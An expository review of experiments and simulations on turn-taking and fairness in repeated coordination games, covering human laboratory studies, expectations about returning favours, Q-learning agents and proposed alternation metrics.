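Sibly, Tisdell and Evans (2015), in *Turn-Taking in Finitely Repeated Symmetric Games*, tested how communication affects turn-taking. Pairs of students played one of three games for 30 rounds, either in silence or with the chance to exchange non-binding messages. In each game, one player got more than the other if exactly one insisted on the better outcome. The games differed in how unequal those payoffs were and in what happened if both players insisted. Sibly and colleagues counted a pair as taking turns if both players switched roles at least four times in a row.

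| Payoffs if one insists | Payoffs if both insist | Pairs taking turns in silence | Pairs taking turns with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 10 | 0 each | 10 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| 20 and 10 | 11 each | 11 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| 29 and 1 | 11 each | 9 of 16 | 16 of 16 |

The first game has the same structure as the Battle of the Exes. Messages can help in that game just by settling who goes first, because neither player then gains by breaking the schedule. In the other two games, a selfish player would always do better in the last round by insisting, so an agreement to take turns depends partly on goodwill. Every pair that could exchange messages still took turns.

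The last rounds also support this distinction. In the first game, 9 of the 10 silent pairs who took turns, and 14 of the 15 talking pairs, were still doing so at the end. In the other two games, 11 of the 20 silent pairs who took turns broke off in the last or second-to-last round, compared with 9 of the 32 talking pairs. Quite a few people therefore kept taking turns when it cost them money, but an observer could not have identified them before the end, because a player who takes turns for 28 rounds may be committed to sharing or may just be waiting for the last round.

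Sibly and colleagues argue that when players could not send messages, most failures to take turns came from resistance rather than ignorance. In all but one of the silent pairs that ended up with both players insisting, one player had tried early on to start taking turns. They classify the players who did not respond as competitive types, who care about not earning less than their partner. However, no pair settled into mutual insistence when messages were possible, so some of the apparently competitive players may not have understood what their silent partner was offering.

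Players can also use messages to make threats. One player in the first game told their partner that they would insist on the better outcome whatever happened, did so for some time, and then gave in.

The share of silent pairs who take turns varies a good deal between laboratories. It was 63 percent in the first game, while Sibly and colleagues cite 93 percent for Kuzmics and colleagues' two-person experiments. The payoffs, participants and criteria for counting a pair all differed, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of how often people take turns in general.

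A shared signal can partly replace conversation. *Coordination in Dynamic Interactions by Converging on Tacitly Agreed Joint Plans* (Le Pargneux, Zeitoun and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which each pair had a red player and a blue player, and a virtual coloured die was rolled before each of 30 rounds. When the die could land on red or blue, five pairs let it decide who got the better outcome, two pairs alternated, and in three pairs the same player consistently got the better outcome. When every face was yellow, so the die gave no useful signal, six pairs alternated and five consistently favoured the same player. These counts include only pairs who kept to one pattern for at least 24 rounds. Across the whole experiment, which also had a third version of the die, more than half the pairs did not.

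### Seeing the partner move

In *Human and macaque pairs employ different coordination strategies* (2023), Moeller, Unakafov and colleagues seated 19 pairs of people face to face across a transparent touchscreen. In each round, both players reached for a red or a blue target. If they chose the same colour, the player who preferred it earned 4 units and the other earned 3. If each chose their own favourite, both earned 2. Each pair played 300 or 400 rounds and had to work out these payoffs for themselves.

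Ten pairs took turns, some every round and some in longer blocks. Five settled on one player's favourite colour, and four failed to coordinate. Three pairs earned the maximum possible total, one by taking turns and two with a fixed winner.

People who took turns were much more likely to understand the game. In interviews afterwards, 14 of the 20 people in turn-taking pairs could explain the payoffs, compared with 1 of the 18 others. Understanding may have led to turn-taking or resulted from it, since people who try different combinations also learn more about their payoffs. Some of the one-sided pairs may have been unfair without either player realising it.

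The members of turn-taking pairs reached for their targets an average of 103 milliseconds apart, compared with 61 in other pairs. This suggests that one player was waiting to see what the other would do. But Moeller and colleagues note that 50 to 60 percent of people took turns in comparable games with explicit instructions, and the 53 percent in their own experiment is no higher. They did not test people who couldn't see their partner, so their experiment cannot show whether seeing the partner made human pairs fairer.

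In the same test, none of nine untrained pairs of macaque monkeys took turns the way human pairs did. Two of the monkeys then practised with a person who switched colours about every 20 rounds, and they learned to follow. When a barrier hid the person's hand, they went back to choosing their own favourite colour. When the two trained monkeys played each other, their choices sometimes alternated in long blocks, but only because whichever monkey moved faster took its favourite and the slower one followed. In the human pairs, the faster player was about as likely to lead the switch to their partner's favourite as to their own. Alternating wins can therefore come from either a race or mutual concessions.

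Real-time play has helped in some other games but not in all of them. Hawkins and Goldstone describe a Prisoner's Dilemma experiment by Daniel Friedman and Ryan Oprea in which the median rate of cooperation was 90 percent in real time and 50 percent when players made eight separate choices. Real time had a weaker effect in *Continuous Time and Communication in a Public-Goods Experiment*, which used groups of four. *A minimum effort coordination game experiment in continuous time*, by Leng, Friesen and colleagues (2025), found no significant difference.

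Playing in real time can remove a useful cue for turn-taking. Zhao (2021), in *Taking Turns in Continuous Time*, points out that separate rounds give players a natural moment to swap, which a continuous game lacks. When Zhao added a regular signal that had no effect on payoffs, players coordinated and alternated much more. Hawkins and Goldstone's real-time players could watch each other within a round and also had distinct rounds to count. An arrangement that runs without a break, such as two parties sharing a machine all day, may need an agreed marker of when a turn ends.

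### The gap between the better and the worse outcome

A larger gap between the two payoffs gives each player more reason to fight for the better one, but it also makes always getting the worse one harder to accept. Lv and colleagues compared payoffs of 250 and 50, 220 and 80, and 180 and 120. Alternation was the most common strategy at every gap. With the smallest gap, some pairs kept choosing the same player's favourite, and others did so for about half the phase until the disadvantaged player resisted. Both patterns were rare when the gap was larger. A player who gets 120 while their partner gets 180 may decide the difference is not worth a dispute.

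Their players also had a third option that paid both of them 100, so they could be fair without taking turns. They coordinated on it in 12 percent of rounds when the gap was largest and 2 percent when it was smallest. A pair that compromises this way earns a third less than it would by alternating. He and Wu (2018), in *Compromise and Coordination*, found that offering a compromise made fixed partners less likely to learn to alternate.

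The other evidence on payoff gaps is weak. Sibly and colleagues found only a small difference between games with payoffs of 20 and 10 and games with payoffs of 29 and 1, and it could have been due to chance.

### What small games leave open

The sums in these experiments were tiny. Perfect sharing would have earned each of Hawkins and Goldstone's players 90 cents at low stakes and $1.25 at high stakes, where winning a round paid only 3 cents more than giving way. In Helbing and colleagues' game, 300 rounds of perfect alternation would have earned each player 3 euros. People can easily be generous with amounts this small, or not care whether they are getting the worse deal, so the results cannot show how often people would take turns over something as valuable as a day's wages.

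Most of the players also had no relationship outside the game. A flatmate or colleague who always gets the worse outcome can complain, ask for something else in return or stop taking part. Coordinating may also change the relationship. *Coordinated decision-making boosts altruistic motivation* found that coordinating repeatedly with the same partner made people more willing to benefit that partner, but found no evidence that it made them more trusting. Online players may not even be sure who their partner is, and some of Le Pargneux and colleagues' participants wondered whether they were playing against a bot.

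Neither player in these games had a stronger claim to the better outcome. Outside the laboratory, one party may need that outcome more or have done more to earn it, and strict alternation may then seem unfair.

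## What people count as fair when the parties are unequal

In the games described so far, taking turns gives both players the same number of good rounds, the same earnings and the largest total the pair can reach. It achieves all three only because the players' positions are symmetric. Suppose two colleagues share a computer, and an hour on it is worth twice as much to the first as to the second. If they split the hours equally, the first gains twice as much. To gain equally, the second needs two hours for every hour the first gets. To get the largest total gain, the first should have all the hours.

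Romero and Zhang (2018), in *Normative conflict and history dependence in repeated coordination games*, studied a version of the Battle of the Sexes with unequal players. In one of their games, player A earns 20 points when they coordinate on A's preferred outcome, while player B earns only 10 when they coordinate on B's.

| | B insists | B gives way |
|---|---|---|
| A insists | −1, −1 | 20, 0 |
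| A gives way | 0, 10 | −1, −1 |

Three standards of fairness imply the same pattern of play when payoffs are equal but different patterns when payoffs are unequal. Each letter in the table below shows which player got its preferred outcome in that round.

| Standard | Six rounds | A's total | B's total | Pair's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | A A A A A A | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Equal turns | A B A B A B | 60 | 30 | 90 |
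| Equal earnings | A B B A B B | 40 | 40 | 80 |

As with equal payoffs, self-interest can't choose between these patterns, because each is stable once both players expect it.

Taking equal turns is simple, and it also gives each player half of the most that player could have earned, 60 out of 120 for A and 30 out of 60 for B. *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (2025) similarly distinguishes proportional earnings from equal earnings in a game where two players can each give up points to help the other. If mutual help would earn one player 4 points and the other 2, the paper calls a strategy "fair" if it keeps their earnings in a 2:1 ratio, and treats equalizing their totals as a separate goal.

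The measures used in earlier experiments rate pairs that take equal turns above pairs that earn equal amounts, though no one has argued that they should. The fairness ratio is based on how often each player gets the better outcome, so it is 1 for the alternating pair and 0.5 for the pair with equal earnings. Efficiency is 75 percent for alternation and 67 percent for equal earnings. Anyone who tests people or language models with unequal payoffs has to decide which quantity the players ought to equalise.

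Equalizing earnings also sacrifices more points as the inequality grows. When A gives up a round to B, A loses 20 points and B gains 10. If A's better outcome were worth 50, A would lose 50 points and B would still gain only 10. Alternation would then give A an average of 25 points a round and B 5, while equal earnings would give each of them about 8.3.

### Equal turns against equal earnings

Romero and Zhang had 144 students play five repeated games each, with a new partner for each game. B's better outcome was always worth 10 points. A's was worth 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 points depending on the game, rising from game to game for half the students and falling for the other half. Games lasted between 67 and 142 rounds, and the players did not know when a game would end.

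When payoffs were unequal, pairs settled on one of the three standards in fewer than half of the games. They took equal turns in 23 percent of games, equalised their earnings in 18 percent and maximised the total in 5 percent. In another 5 percent, B got its way every time, which produces the smallest total a pair can earn if they always coordinate.

Pairs without a standard still coordinated some of the time. Students playing their first game coordinated in 64 percent of rounds when payoffs were equal and in 57 percent when A's better outcome was worth 50, a difference that could be chance. In the mixed equilibrium, they would have coordinated in only about 15 and 10 percent. But pairs in the equal game were at least twice as likely to settle on a lasting standard. Inequality apparently hindered agreement on a standard more than it hindered coordination in individual rounds.

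Part of the difficulty was that players tended to favour the standard that suited them. Those in A's position more often signalled that they wanted equal turns, while those in B's position preferred equal earnings. In one game with payoffs of 20 and 10, A kept alternating while B held out for equal earnings, and they averaged 4.5 points a round each. Equal earnings would have paid both of them 6.7. Alternation would have paid A 10 and B 5, so even B would have earned more by accepting it. B wrote afterwards that the aim had been to "make everyone earn equal money". B may well have been sincere, but equal earnings would also have paid B more than alternation.

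Romero and Zhang found a precedent in a bargaining experiment by Kagel, Kim and Moser, in which two people divided 100 chips, each worth 10 cents to one of them and 30 cents to the other. There too, people chose between equal chips and equal money according to whichever favored them.

Very few pairs chose the pattern with the largest total, and Romero and Zhang doubt that even those players cared about the total, because their play in other games did not fit that goal. But that pattern paid B nothing in any round, which made this a severe test. People who refuse it might still accept a smaller sacrifice for a larger total.

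Earlier games shaped what pairs did later. If both players had previously settled on equal turns with other partners, they were 48 percentage points more likely to do so again. For equal earnings the increase was 86 points, even though equalizing earnings takes two good rounds for B for each of A's in one game and three in the next. The players seem to have carried over a principle rather than a habit of pressing certain buttons. Some of this effect may come from the kind of people in these pairs, but that can't explain all of it, since turn-taking also became more common over time among students who had started with the most unequal game.

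The order of the games also mattered. Students who began with equal payoffs learned to alternate when alternating satisfied every standard, and many kept alternating after it stopped producing equal earnings. In the third game, these students and those who had begun with the most unequal payoffs both faced payoffs of 30 and 10. Those who had begun with equal payoffs took equal turns in 33 percent of games and equalised earnings in 14 percent, compared with 19 and 25 percent for those who had begun with the most unequal payoffs. These differences are only suggestive because there were just 12 groups of six students on each side, but an analysis of all the unequal games showed the same pattern.

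Equalising earnings takes more effort than alternating because players have to count. Most of Kuzmics and colleagues' pairs did not do it when the gain in equality was small, but Romero and Zhang's players did in 52 of the 288 unequal games. One player described watching the running totals and letting one side earn for a while, then switching so that the other could catch up. A large enough inequality can evidently make people put up with a complicated rule.

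### When one member can do the job more cheaply

People respond differently when a chore is a bigger burden for some than for others. In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone in a group benefits if at least one member does an unpleasant task, but each would rather leave it to somebody else. For example, someone has to get up for the crying baby or stay sober to drive the others home. In *Take One for the Team!*, Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015) had small groups play this game repeatedly. Members with equal burdens took turns, but in unequal groups the member with the smallest burden usually did the task.

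Przepiorka, Bouman and de Kwaadsteniet (2021), in *The emergence of conventions in the repeated volunteer's dilemma*, confirmed this with groups of three who played 48 rounds. Every member received 80 cents in a round if anyone volunteered and nothing if nobody did. Volunteering cost 50 cents, but in some groups one "strong" member paid only 30 cents to volunteer.

Over three rounds, an unequal group would earn the following amounts, in cents.

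| Who volunteers | Strong member | Each of the others | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strong member every time | 150 | 240 | 630 |
| Each member once | 210 | 190 | 590 |

If the strong member always volunteers, being good at the task becomes a disadvantage. With equal turns, the strong member earns slightly more than the others. To earn the same, the strong member would have to volunteer in five of every eleven rounds, and each of the others in three.

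Przepiorka and colleagues measured the share of rounds in which a group followed a pattern for at least three rounds running.

| | One member always volunteers | All three take turns |
|---|---|---|
| Equal costs | 6% | 34% |
| One strong member, the same person throughout | 30% | 7% |
| One strong member, chosen at random every round | 54% | 1% |

In the last two rows, the member who always volunteers is the strong one. But groups with a permanent strong member followed neither pattern in most of their rounds, so leaving the task to that person was a common tendency rather than a rule.

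People accepted the largest total payoff here, while Romero and Zhang's players almost never did, partly because the sacrifice was smaller. A strong member who always volunteered still earned 50 cents a round. The real difference in costs also mattered, because merely setting one member apart was not enough to make the others expect that member to do the work. When costs were equal and one member only appeared in a different colour on the screen, groups never left the task to that member, and turn-taking remained the most common pattern.

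Results from the random version suggest that people minded the unequal burden. When a new strong member is drawn every round, the group can always give the task to the member with the lowest cost and still share the cost evenly in the long run. Groups followed that rule in 54 percent of rounds, compared with 30 percent in the fixed version, where the same member would have carried the whole cost. Some groups in the fixed version may therefore have failed to follow the rule because it was unfair to one member, or because that member refused.

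In another version, volunteering cost one member 60 cents and the other two 50 cents each, but the higher cost did not reliably excuse that member. The other two alternated between themselves in 17 percent of rounds, which spared the third. All three took turns in 32 percent, although the difference could be due to chance.

Przepiorka and colleagues found no sign that selfishness explains the one-sided pattern. They measured how generously each participant divided money with a stranger, and groups of generous people were no less likely to leave the task to the strong member. When costs were equal, more generous groups took turns less, apparently because their members often volunteered at the same time. This link between generosity and turn-taking did not clearly reappear in their follow-up study.

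### When people expect a favour to be returned

Rank can change expectations even if the payoffs stay the same. In *People have systematic expectations linking social relationships to patterns of reciprocal altruism*, Chen and Saxe (2023) asked 59 adults to read short stories in which one person did something generous for another, such as buying coffee for a meeting. The readers then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely the two characters were to expect the same person, or the other one, to do it next time.

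If one character had higher rank or influence, readers expected the same person to be generous again, with an average rating of 5.25, against 3.48 for swapping roles. If the two were equals, the ratings were 4.49 for the same person and 4.75 for swapping, too close to show a clear preference. Readers who knew nothing about the relationship did not clearly favour either pattern. One might predict more turn-taking from laboratory games, in which strangers of equal standing have little else to guide them.

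Chen and Saxe's later experiments, reported in *How taking turns communicates desired equality in social relationships* (2024), found a clearer preference for turn-taking between equals. When the characters had equal status, readers gave alternating an average rating of 4.98 and repeating 4.48. When status was unequal, they rated repeating higher, whichever character had been generous first. Readers also rated five possible motives for returning a favour. They rated the wish to show that one wants an equal relationship highest, ahead of helping the other person, gaining in the long run and keeping the benefits even. On this account, taking turns shares out the benefits and also shows what kind of relationship the parties want, so someone who keeps accepting favours without returning them may cause offence even if the favours are worth very little.

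*Would you return a favor?*, from MIT News, describes further experiments by Chen and Saxe in which readers expected generosity between people of unequal rank to continue in the same direction, whether the higher- or lower-ranked person had been generous first. A professor might always buy coffee for her students, or a student might always carry groceries for his resident advisor. Saxe suggests that following precedent may be the ordinary way of doing things, and that people take on the extra work of tracking turns when they want to remain equals.

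People sometimes expect the stronger party to come out ahead. Chen and Saxe describe an experiment by de Kwaadsteniet and van Dijk about a professor and a student who had agreed to meet at a train station but forgotten to say which one. Participants thought both would go to the station that was more convenient for the professor. Chen and Saxe also note that a person who loses less when coordination fails can demand better terms and expect to get them. If a missed meeting delays the student by a month and the professor by only an hour, the student has good reason to go wherever the professor is likely to be. This explains why the professor gets the better outcome but doesn't show that the outcome is fair, since one could as easily argue that the student deserves more consideration for having more to lose.

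These studies asked people what would happen next, and people can predict an arrangement without approving of it. A participant who expects the junior police officer to keep doing the paperwork may still think the work should be shared.

### Whether going along shows that a pattern is fair

Some people tolerate an unfavourable convention much more readily than others. In *Solving strategic social coordination via Bayesian learning* (2025), Lamba, Houlihan and Saxe tested this with 675 people who played the Asymmetric Social Exchange game. In each round, both players chose between a high bid and a low bid, such as $8 and $4. If they chose differently, each received what they had bid; otherwise, both got nothing.

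Each participant played 34 rounds with each of four partners, in a mixed order. One was openly a computer that chose at random. The other three seemed to be people online but were scripted. One always bid high, one always bid low and one alternated. Lamba and colleagues analysed the rounds with the two partners that never changed their bid.

Participants coordinated far less often with the partner who always bid high. They could earn money with that partner only by taking the smaller share every time, and many people refused in round after round, although others went along. Only one of the 136 rounds counted towards the bonus, so turning down a $4 share cost only about 3 cents on average. Refusing could not change the partner's bids, which were scripted, but the participants did not know that and may have been trying to teach the partner to share.

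People who reported more anxiety about social situations were more likely to accept the smaller share. Anxiety made no difference to how they played with the partner who always bid low, so the result doesn't just reflect better coordination. Lamba and colleagues fitted a statistical model that separated how well participants learned a partner's habits from how strongly their choices showed a dislike of earning less. Anxiety made no difference to learning, but the more anxious participants' choices showed less of that dislike. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the behaviour, because a simpler model with no such preference did slightly better in a formal comparison. A model fitted to choices also cannot distinguish people who don't mind earning less from people who do mind but want to avoid friction.

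If B has gone along with A's preference for months, and knows B's own interests better than any observer does, then perhaps B has accepted the unequal convention and nobody else should call it unfair. This defence has some merit because B may have reasons that the payoffs leave out. For example, A may have done B a favour elsewhere, or B may not care much about restaurants. An outsider who insisted on strict alternation could make both of them worse off.

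But B would also go along with an arrangement that B thought thoroughly unfair if holding out seemed likely to leave B worse off. Przepiorka and colleagues make a similar point about their strong members, who may have kept volunteering because stopping could have done more harm than good. A partner who complies may be content, may resent the arrangement but expect to do worse by resisting, or may never have realised that another pattern was possible.

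People can come to endorse a convention they follow, but researchers have to measure endorsement separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* warns that accounts which identify norms with recurrent behaviour explain conformity only partly. In *How Norms Emerge from Conventions (and Change)*, Przepiorka, Szekely and colleagues (2022) asked participants in a volunteer's dilemma what they thought people ought to do and whether they approved of what others did. Conventions that arose without discussion gained moral weight within a single session and then resisted changes in the payoffs, especially if they gave equal outcomes. Some compliance therefore reflects approval, but if people approve of a pattern simply because it has become established, their approval is weak evidence that the pattern was fair to begin with.

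Philosophers disagree about how much the other side's support for a convention should count. *The Fair Share Theory of Conventional Normativity* discusses Laura Valentini's proposal that people should follow conventions out of respect for those who support them. The paper argues instead that conventions bind people because following them is a way of doing their fair share of what everyone owes together. On this view, a flatmate who has always done the dishes without complaint may still have done more than their fair share.

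Resistance to a convention doesn't show that it is unfair, either. Romero and Zhang's player who held out for equal earnings rejected an arrangement that many people would call fair, and both sides earned less as a result. If we treated a lack of complaints as proof that a convention was fair, we should also treat complaints as proof that it was unfair, and anyone could then discredit a convention by objecting to it.

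A partner's conduct is therefore better judged by what the other side would have lost by refusing, whether the partner ever responded to an attempt to change the pattern, and whether it would apply the same standard with the positions reversed. The other side's consent does not reveal these things. Someone who wants equal turns as A but equal earnings as B is choosing whichever standard favours them. The same criteria apply to an AI agent. The program that always bid high treated all 675 participants the same way, but anyone who judged it by how often people went along would have rated it higher when it played with anxious people.

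## Reinforcement-learning agents and the measurement of turn-taking

Reinforcement-learning agents lack the habits and ideas about fairness that people bring to these games. They try actions and come to favour those that have been rewarded. Researchers can simulate such agents to find out how far trial and error alone can lead towards turn-taking.

### Q-learning in the Battle of the Sexes

Most of these simulations use Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table of Q-values that estimate the reward each action will bring in each state. A state is whatever the agent can observe before it chooses. In independent Q-learning, each player learns only from its own rewards and treats the other player as part of the environment. Each round has four steps.

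1. The agent looks up its current state.
2. It usually picks the action with the highest Q-value in that state, but with a small probability it picks at random, so that it keeps exploring.
3. It receives its payoff, r.
4. It updates the Q-value of the action it took:

new Q = old Q + μ × (r + γ × best Q in the next state − old Q)

The learning rate μ determines how far the estimate moves after each round. The discount factor γ determines how much later rewards count.

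Suppose A and B play the Battle of the Sexes with payoffs of 10 and 7. They don't remember earlier rounds, their Q-values all start at 0, and their learning rate is 0.3. For simplicity, only the current payoff counts (γ = 0). They choose at random until they first meet, which happens to be at the football.

| Rounds together at the football | A's Q-value for football | B's Q-value for football | Both Q-values for ballet |
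|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 6.6 | 4.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 9.7 | 6.8 | 0 |

After the first meeting, football has the higher value for both agents, so both choose it again, and each further success widens the gap.

B still tries the ballet now and then. If each agent picks at random in 10 percent of rounds, each goes to the ballet in 5 percent. B finds A there on one attempt in 20, so the ballet earns B an average of 0.5 points per attempt, although B gets 10 when A is there too. A single meeting raises B's Q-value for ballet from 0 to 3, and B would need four in a row to raise it above 7. If the two had first met at the ballet, B would have had the same advantage that A has now. Simulations usually begin with much more exploration and reduce it gradually, which lets the agents try both events, but the pattern that is ahead when exploration fades still tends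 to persist.

These agents cannot learn to take turns. Each has one Q-value for football and one for ballet, so its preferred action is the same in every round until the values change. The Q-values don't depend on what happened in the previous round, so the agent cannot represent the rule "my turn next".

Remembering the last outcome solves that problem, because the agent then has separate Q-values for rounds after football and rounds after ballet. Two such agents can coordinate in four ways.

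| After football | After ballet | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Football | Football | Football every time |
| Ballet | Ballet | Ballet every time |
| Football | Ballet | Whichever came first, every time |
| Ballet | Football | Alternation |

Only one of the four is alternation. The other three always give the same player its favourite outcome and are just as stable. Memory therefore allows turn-taking but does not make it likely.

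### Attempts to reproduce human turn-taking

In 2005, Helbing and colleagues fitted a trial-and-error learning model to their drivers' behavior. Later researchers tried to match how quickly and how often people share, usually by extending the basic model.

In *Loss aversion fosters coordination among independent reinforcement learners*, agents that remembered the last outcome played the Battle of the Exes. With ordinary rewards, pairs in the simultaneous game could always learn to take turns, but only with a discount factor above 0.995, a learning rate below 0.5 and more than 100,000 rounds. Humans need around 25 rounds, according to the paper. In the real-time game, agents learned to put off the decision indefinitely by repeatedly switching direction, until the experimenters capped the length of a round.

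The experimenters then changed the agents' reward. Each agent compared its earnings over the last two rounds with its partner's and, if it was behind, subtracted a fraction α of the gap from its reward. With α at 0.5, agents became fair within 10,000 rounds in both versions of the game, although some pairs ended up colliding forever.

A calculation with payoffs of 4 and 1 suggests why this worked. A player who has had the worse coffee twice in a row has earned 2, while the partner has earned 8. Subtracting half the gap, 3, from the player's latest payoff of 1 gives −2. If the player then causes a collision, the two-round totals become 1 and 4, and the payoff of 0 counts as −1.5. After a second collision the totals are equal, so the payoff stays at 0. The losing player therefore does better by fighting than by giving way, which makes dominance unstable. Under alternation, both players earn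 5 over any two rounds, so nothing is subtracted.

The two-round window matters because it is exactly one cycle of alternation. The experimenters had in effect built a preference for equal shares over two rounds into the reward. Their result shows that such a preference is enough to produce turn-taking quickly, but it doesn't show that people take turns for that reason.

In economics, "loss aversion" usually means that people weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. In prospect theory, a model of how people make risky choices, gains and losses are judged against a reference point, and a loss typically weighs about 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. In *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026) simulate games in which agents with these preferences stand in for people and ordinary reward maximisers stand in for AI. No people take part, and Waldner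 and colleagues offer the work as an early analytical framework, without claiming that it predicts how people and AI will behave.

*Modeling the Formation of Social Conventions from Embodied Real-Time Interactions* (Freire, Moulin-Frier and colleagues, 2018) added reflexes instead. It simulated small wheeled robots playing the Battle of the Exes. A reactive layer steered each robot towards the rewards and away from the other robot. A learning layer above it recorded whether the robot had got the better reward, the worse one or nothing in the last round. At the start of each round, the learning layer could send the robot to either reward or let the reflexes determine the choice. In the simultaneous game, where the robots cannot swerve, they had only the learning layer.

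The table compares them with Hawkins and Goldstone's human pairs at high stakes.

| | Efficiency | Fairness ratio | Average surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, real time | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Robots, real time | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.09 |
| People, simultaneous | about 0.70 | 0.51 | about 0.6 |
| Robots, simultaneous | 0.46 | 0.50 | 1.16 |

The fairness ratios match almost perfectly, but Freire and colleagues had searched for the learning settings that best fitted these same human data. The robots match people less well in the other columns. Without reflexes, they coordinated less often than two players tossing coins, who would succeed in half the rounds. Their outcomes were also much harder to predict than people's in both versions. Some pairs of robots settled into turn-taking and others into dominance, but the robots resembled people mostly in the averages. Freire and colleagues suggest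 that one reason for the difference is that a person can grasp "we take turns" as a single idea, whereas the robot has to learn separately what to do after a good round and what to do after a bad one.

In the journal version, Freire and colleagues (2020) also switched off the learning layer, leaving the robots with only their reflexes. These robots could not have had any convention, yet their fairness ratios were 0.71 at high stakes and 0.74 at low stakes, higher than those of the complete model. Tossing a fair coin to decide who won each successful round would have given roughly 0.75.

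*The Role of Reinforcement Learning in the Emergence of Conventions* (2022) tested whether representing the choices differently would help. It simulated the three-person volunteer's dilemma with three kinds of Q-learner and compared the results with Diekmann and Przepiorka's human groups. Those groups took turns when their members' costs were equal and tended to leave the job to the member with the lowest cost when costs differed.

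- ClassicQ remembered its own last two actions and decided each round whether to volunteer.
- SequenceX chose a complete plan for the next three rounds, such as "wait, volunteer, wait".
- VolunteerX chose only when to volunteer next: now, after one round or after two. It could also sit out one round and then choose again.

ClassicQ reproduced behavior in the unequal groups well, with a typical error of about 4 percentage points in how often each pattern occurred. In the equal groups its error was 26 points, because one agent usually did most of the volunteering. VolunteerX and SequenceX had errors of 5 and 7 points in the equal groups, but much larger errors in the unequal groups. No single learner with fixed settings closely matched people's behavior in both types of group.

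Three VolunteerX agents take turns if they all adopt the plan "wait two rounds, then volunteer" and start it at different times. The designers offered this plan as a single choice, so the agents only had to learn that it was rewarding and stagger their starts. S#, a learning program that researchers have tested with people, also chooses among whole strategies. Even with most of the turn-taking rule built in, the simulated VolunteerX groups needed up to 100 rounds to settle, while the human groups had played only 48 to 56. The paper concludes that agents generally matched people better when they expected rewards based on the whole group's earnings, but all the best-fitting versions it lists were selfish.

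### Measuring the order of turns

The robots shared evenly without any convention, so a fairness ratio alone may not show whether agents follow one. *The Coordination Gap*, published in March 2026, proposes measures that depend on the order of wins.

The turn-taking metrics use Perfect Alternation as their reference point. In Perfect Alternation, each of n agents wins exactly once in every run of n consecutive rounds. For two agents this is A B A B, and for three it could be A B C A B C. Each metric scores every run of n consecutive rounds from 0 to 1 and averages the scores. Perfect Alternation scores 1 on every metric.

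The paper uses six metrics and treats three as primary. The formulas use four counts for each window: f, the number of agents that reached the prize at least once; τ, the total number of arrivals; w, the number of rounds with a sole winner; and g, the number of agents with exactly one sole win.

- CALT, for complete alternation, is (f/τ)² multiplied by a penalty for ties. The penalty factor is 1 if every round has a sole winner and 0 if everyone arrives together every time.
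- EALT, for exclusive alternation, is w × f / n².
- AALT, for absolute alternation, is g/τ.

The other three are simpler or squared versions of these. FALT, for example, is just f/τ.

Two pairs each play ten rounds of the Battle of the Exes without a collision. In one pair, the round winners are A B A B A B A B A B, and in the other they are A A A A A B B B B B. Each player wins five rounds, so both pairs have a fairness ratio of 1.

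The second record has nine overlapping windows of two rounds: four are A A, one is A B and four are B B. In an A A window, one agent arrives twice, so f is 1 and τ is 2. CALT is (1/2)², or 0.25, with no penalty because nobody tied. EALT is 2 × 1/4, or 0.5, and AALT is 0 because neither agent has exactly one win. The B B windows score the same, and the A B window scores 1 on all three measures. The average CALT is (8 × 0.25 + 1)/9, or 0.33.

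| Ten rounds | Fairness ratio | Average surprisal | CALT | EALT | AALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A B A B A B A B A B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A A A A A B B B B B | 1 | 0.40 bits | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| A A A A A A A A A A | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |

The alternation metrics place five rounds each much closer to dominance than to taking turns. Whether a human partner would agree depends on what they know and on how long the arrangement lasts. If B has to stop after five rounds, A will have earned 20 cents and B only 5 under five rounds each, compared with 14 and 11 under alternation. B also can't tell from the first five rounds whether A ever intends to give way, so B may reasonably start a dispute or leave. Order also matters if the good outcome is worth more early on, as with a shared car in the week before a holiday.

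Long turns may be just as fair as short ones, and more convenient, if both sides have agreed on the schedule and can rely on it. Two families who share a cottage would probably rather swap every week than every night. The metrics do not account for this. A pair that swaps every two rounds, A A B B A A B B, has a long-run CALT of 0.625, the same as the average score of a pair that never collides and has each winner decided by a coin toss. CALT measures how close a record is to strict alternation, so a low score can reflect either an orderly pattern of longer turns or no pattern at all.

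### Learners that alternate less than chance

*The Coordination Gap* applies these metrics to the Honey-Jar Game. Each agent starts two steps from the prize. At every step, all agents see one another's positions and simultaneously choose whether to move or stay. The episode, or round, ends when at least one agent reaches the prize. An agent that arrives alone gets 100 points. If several but not all arrive together, each gets either 100/n or 100/n² points, depending on the version. If all arrive together, none of them gets any points. Agents that have not arrived also get nothing.

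The Honey-Jar Game is winner-take-all, so it differs from the Battle of the Exes even with two players. A player who gives way in the Honey-Jar Game gets 0, the same as in a collision, whereas in the Battle of the Exes that player gets the worse coffee, which is better than a collision. With two players, neither can therefore lose anything within a single episode of the Honey-Jar Game by going for the honey, and only the prospect of later turns gives them a reason to hold back. Learners that fail to take turns in this game might still take turns in one that rewards the player who gives way.

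The paper first calculates what agents would score by chance. An agent that moves or stays with equal probability first reaches the prize at step t with probability (t − 1)/2ᵗ. Two such agents arrive together with probability 5/27, so one of them wins alone in about 81 percent of episodes. Both episodes in a window have a sole winner 66 percent of the time, and the average CALT in those windows is 0.625. One of the two is a tie 30 percent of the time, which scores 0.22, and two ties score 0. The expected CALT is therefore about 0.48, and 10,000 simulated episodes gave 0.486. The same random play had an efficiency of 0.82 and a fairness ratio of 0.97, which could easily be mistaken for successful coordination without the baseline.

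The Q-learners did worse than these random agents. The table shows results for agents that remembered who won the last episode, with tie payoffs of 100/n.

| Agents | CALT, learned | CALT, random | CALT difference | EALT difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.322 | 0.486 | −34% | −21% |
| 3 | 0.142 | 0.359 | −60% | −63% |
| 5 | 0.062 | 0.243 | −74% | −76% |
| 8 | 0.047 | 0.147 | −68% | −57% |
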